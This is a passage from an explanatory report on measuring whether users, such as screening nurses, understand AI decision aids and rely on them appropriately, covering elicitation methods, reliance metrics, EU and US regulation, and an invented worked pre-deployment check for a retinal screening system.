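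Experience with one system may not carry over to another that does the same job. Retinal Physician also describes a 2025 comparison of eight systems on 201,438 English screening visits. The systems wrongly flagged between 4.3 and 61.4 per cent of visits by patients with no visible retinopathy. About 65 per cent of the people screened in England have none, so for every 1,000 people screened, the system with the lowest rate would wrongly flag about 28 and the system with the highest about 400. A nurse who had learned to take the first system's flags seriously would give far too much weight to the second's.

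### Finding out what users believe

Visits and interviews can uncover problems that nobody thought to ask about. To check whether a user's beliefs are accurate, a deployer needs a way to elicit them and a standard to compare them with. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, sort the elicitation methods into four families and note that each rests on different assumptions about what counts as a mental model. The table gives an invented question for each family and one assumption behind it.

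| Method | Question for a nurse | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews and written answers | How does the system decide that an image is unusable? | She can put her beliefs into words |
| Thinking aloud, or teaching someone else | Can you explain the system to a new colleague? | Talking about the system doesn't change what she believes |
| Rating scales and prediction tests | Will the system accept this image? | The chosen cases cover the beliefs that matter |
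| Drawing and card sorting | Can you draw what happens to an image after you upload it? | Her beliefs have parts that she can lay out |

A nurse may do well on one of these tests and badly on another, because she can know which images the system will reject without knowing why, or the reverse. If she has to decide whether to retake a photograph, the prediction test is more relevant. It is a practical form of the simulatability test. Degani and Heymann's formal comparison of modes can check the software around the system.

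*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026), a systematic review of 88 studies, found that some researchers aim to evaluate how well people understand a particular system, while others look for popular theories about a whole class of systems, such as voice assistants. A deployer needs the first kind of evidence, because a survey of what people think about medical AI in general won't show whether nurses understand the system in their own clinic.

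The review also found that researchers chose methods based more on the type of system and the habits of their research community than on a theory of mental models. Two studies can therefore both report that users understood a system but use "understood" in different senses. The reviewers derived nine guidelines to help researchers choose methods more deliberately.

Many studies assumed that users know how a system behaves or how it works inside. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy found that others assumed users think in analogies or treat the system as a kind of person. A questionnaire about inputs and outputs could miss such beliefs. For example, a nurse who thinks of retinal software as a junior doctor may expect it to mention any disease it comes across, although it looks for only one.

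Some of the most important beliefs about agents concern what they can access. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent can't read the files listed in `.gitignore`, which tells version-control software what to leave out. If the agent can read them, the programmer may unknowingly send passwords or other sensitive data to an outside company. A deployer could detect this belief by asking the programmer, "Can the agent open this file?", but not by watching whether the programmer accepts good code.

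### Measuring what users do with advice

Users can also hold an accurate belief and fail to act on it, so a deployer needs to look at their decisions as well. Asking people how much they rely on a system is a poor substitute. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the system followed its advice more often (r = 0.425), but their reports accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed it.

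Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures of behaviour in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). The user first answers alone, then sees the system's advice, and then gives a final answer. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases in which her first answer was wrong and the advice was right:

RAIR = cases where she switches to the right advice / cases where she was wrong and the advice was right

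Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases in which her first answer was right and the advice was wrong:

RSR = cases where she keeps her right answer / cases where she was right and the advice was wrong

Suppose three nurses each decide whether to refer 100 patients. On their own, each nurse is right for 75 patients, while the system is right for 85. Each nurse and the system are both right for 65 patients and both wrong for 5. For 20 patients only the system is right, and for 10 only the nurse is.

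| Nurse | Switches to right advice | Keeps her right answer | RAIR | RSR | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 100% | 0% | 85 |
| B | 14 of 20 | 4 of 10 | 70% | 40% | 83 |
| C | 12 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 60% | 100% | 87 |

Nurse A accepts everything, so she scores the same as the system. Nurse C ignores a lot of good advice but never accepts bad advice, and has the highest score. A deployer who saw only the final scores would think the three nurses were similar.

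An aid can improve one measure and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw only feature-based explanations, but their RSR was 1.0 to 24.6 per cent lower than among people who saw no explanation. Chen and colleagues had found, by contrast, that examples reduced overreliance, so a deployer can't assume that either result will hold for its own users.

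A combined score for appropriate reliance can hide whether people can tell right advice from wrong. When most advice is right, they can raise their score just by accepting more of it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. However, people rejected wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 per cent) as without them (40.0 per cent), and the study found no evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

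Names for these outcomes also vary. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), researchers use three main views of appropriate reliance and have done little to establish which is valid across fields. Switching from a wrong answer to correct advice is "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. A deployer comparing published results therefore needs to look at the counts behind the labels.

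### Relying too often, or in the wrong cases

A user can follow a system too often, or she can follow it about as often as she should but in the wrong cases. Ziyang Guo, Yifan Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the two. They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she chooses the system's answer. They then compare her with an imaginary decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the available information, and calculate four scores:

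- *R*₀ is the score from always following whichever of the two is better overall.
- *R* is the imaginary decision-maker's score.
- *R*ₘ is the best score that anyone could get while following the system as often as this person does.
- *B* is the person's actual score.

The gap between *R* and *R*₀ is what the pair could gain by combining their answers well. The two losses are shares of that gap:

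reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) / (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

For the three nurses, *R*₀ is 85, the system's own score. If the images contain enough information to settle every disagreement correctly, *R* is 95, because the only remaining errors are the five cases that both get wrong. The possible gain is then 10 points.

| Nurse | Follows the system when they disagree | *R*ₘ | *B* | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
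|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 30 | 85 | 85 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | 20 of 30 | 95 | 83 | 0 | 1.2 |
| C | 12 of 30 | 87 | 87 | 0.8 | 0 |

Nurse B follows the system exactly as often as she should, so telling her to trust it more or less would not help. She needs to learn which cases it gets wrong. Nurse C already chooses well and would gain by following the system more often. Nurse A has no discrimination loss only because she never chooses between the two answers, so a low discrimination loss does not prove skill.

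The value of *R* depends on how much the images show about whether the nurse or the system is right. If they show nothing, a nurse's best policy is to follow the system in every disagreement, because it is right in 20 of the 30. Nurse A would then have made no mistake, despite an RSR of zero. Researchers rarely know how much the cases show, so Ziyang Guo and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower limit for *R*. The upper limit assumes a perfect reasoner could know the answer to every case. The lower limit comes from grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group.

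They applied this to Gagan Bansal's 2021 experiment, in which explanations made people more likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. In the part that used questions from a law school admission test, participants followed the system too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the reduction came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. A designer who knew only that people relied on the system too much might have tried to make them more sceptical, when they needed help recognising its errors.

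In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the system was so much better than the participants that even the best use of both answers would have gained little over the system alone. A deployer that finds this in its own trial may gain more from changing who makes the decision than from training users.

All these measures require users to answer before they see the advice. The experiments on apartment prices suggested that answering first can make people notice more. If nurses will see the advice immediately in their daily work, a test that makes them answer first may overestimate how much they notice on the job.

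### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 13 requires a design that lets the deployer interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, limitations and foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people who oversee the system understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

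These duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

US law exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. Guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), revised in January 2026, explains how developers can meet this condition, for instance by describing the software's logic and data in plain language. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify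 for the exemption, so the FDA would regulate systems like the two described above as devices.

None of these provisions requires a test of what users understand. The European articles require a design that enables understanding, so a provider could cite a clear manual as evidence without showing that anyone had learned from it. The US exemption depends on whether a doctor can review the basis for a recommendation, not on whether she does so or decides better as a result. Awareness of automation bias may not be enough either, since the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment knew that the automatic checks were incomplete and still missed most of the silent faults.

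The FDA's separate guidance on human factors comes closer. In it, the agency expects makers of devices that could cause serious harm if misused to test whether the intended users can operate them safely. A hospital can ask for the results, but the test users may differ from its own staff. The guidance also doesn't prescribe a measure of whether users accept good advice and reject bad advice.

### A worked check before deployment

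The following check is an illustration, and the system, the nurses and the numbers are invented. A health service plans to use a system that reads retinal photographs and displays either "refer" or "no referral needed". It looks only for diabetic retinopathy. The service tests ten nurses in five steps:

1. It lists the decisions that nurses will make, which are whether to accept the advice and what to do when the system rejects an image.
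2. It sets pass marks in advance: an RAIR of 85 per cent and an RSR of 70 per cent.
3. It chooses 40 photographs from its own clinics for which specialists have established the right decision. The system's advice is right on 20 and wrong on 10, and it rejects the other 10. An ordinary sample would contain too few errors, since a system that is right 95 per cent of the time makes only about two in 40 cases.
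4. It asks each nurse to predict what the system will display for several further photographs, and to explain why.
5. For each of the 40, the nurse makes her own decision, sees the output and decides again.

For all ten photographs with wrong advice, the system displays "no referral needed" for a patient who needs one. Four show retinopathy that the system missed, and six show another eye disease. The middle column of the table gives the results.

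| What nurses did | First test | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 45 of 50 (90%) | 43 of 50 (86%) |
| Kept a right answer, missed retinopathy | 14 of 20 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Kept a right answer, other eye disease | 10 of 40 (25%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| RSR (the two rows above combined) | 24 of 60 (40%) | 46 of 60 (77%) |

The nurses fail on RSR, mostly because of patients with other eye diseases. This is because seven of the ten nurses think of the system as a doctor who examines the whole eye. In the prediction test, they expect it to display "refer" for a photograph with signs of glaucoma.

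The service therefore changes the message to "No diabetic retinopathy found. Other diseases not checked", and tells nurses to refer anyone they suspect of having another disease. It then repeats the test with new photographs. For simplicity, the nurses' first answers are assumed to be as good as before. The nurses now pass on both measures, although practice may explain some of the improvement. A stricter test would leave half of them with the old message for comparison. The figures are also imprecise, because an RSR of 40 per cent based on 60 decisions has a margin of error of about 12 points, and probably more because the same ten nurses made all the decisions.

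The service also has to work out what the change would mean in ordinary use, where errors are rarer than in the test. Suppose the advice is right for 950 patients in every 1,000, and the 50 errors are of the same kinds as in the test. About 11 more patients with eye disease would get a referral. But nurses would also keep more of their own mistaken referrals, so about 10 more healthy patients would see a specialist. The change is probably worth it if someone would otherwise lose their sight, but it depends on how many appointments the specialists have.

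RAIR and RSR don't measure two remaining problems. In 40 of the 100 decisions with wrong advice, the nurse also thought at first that the patient needed no referral. Knowing the system better wouldn't have helped her, because she didn't recognise the disease. In 30 of the 100 decisions about rejected images, nurses sent the patient home because the eye looked healthy to them. In response, the service has a specialist review every rejected image, as the researchers in Thailand did. It also schedules another test for two months later, in case nurses forget what the system leaves out, and one after each update.
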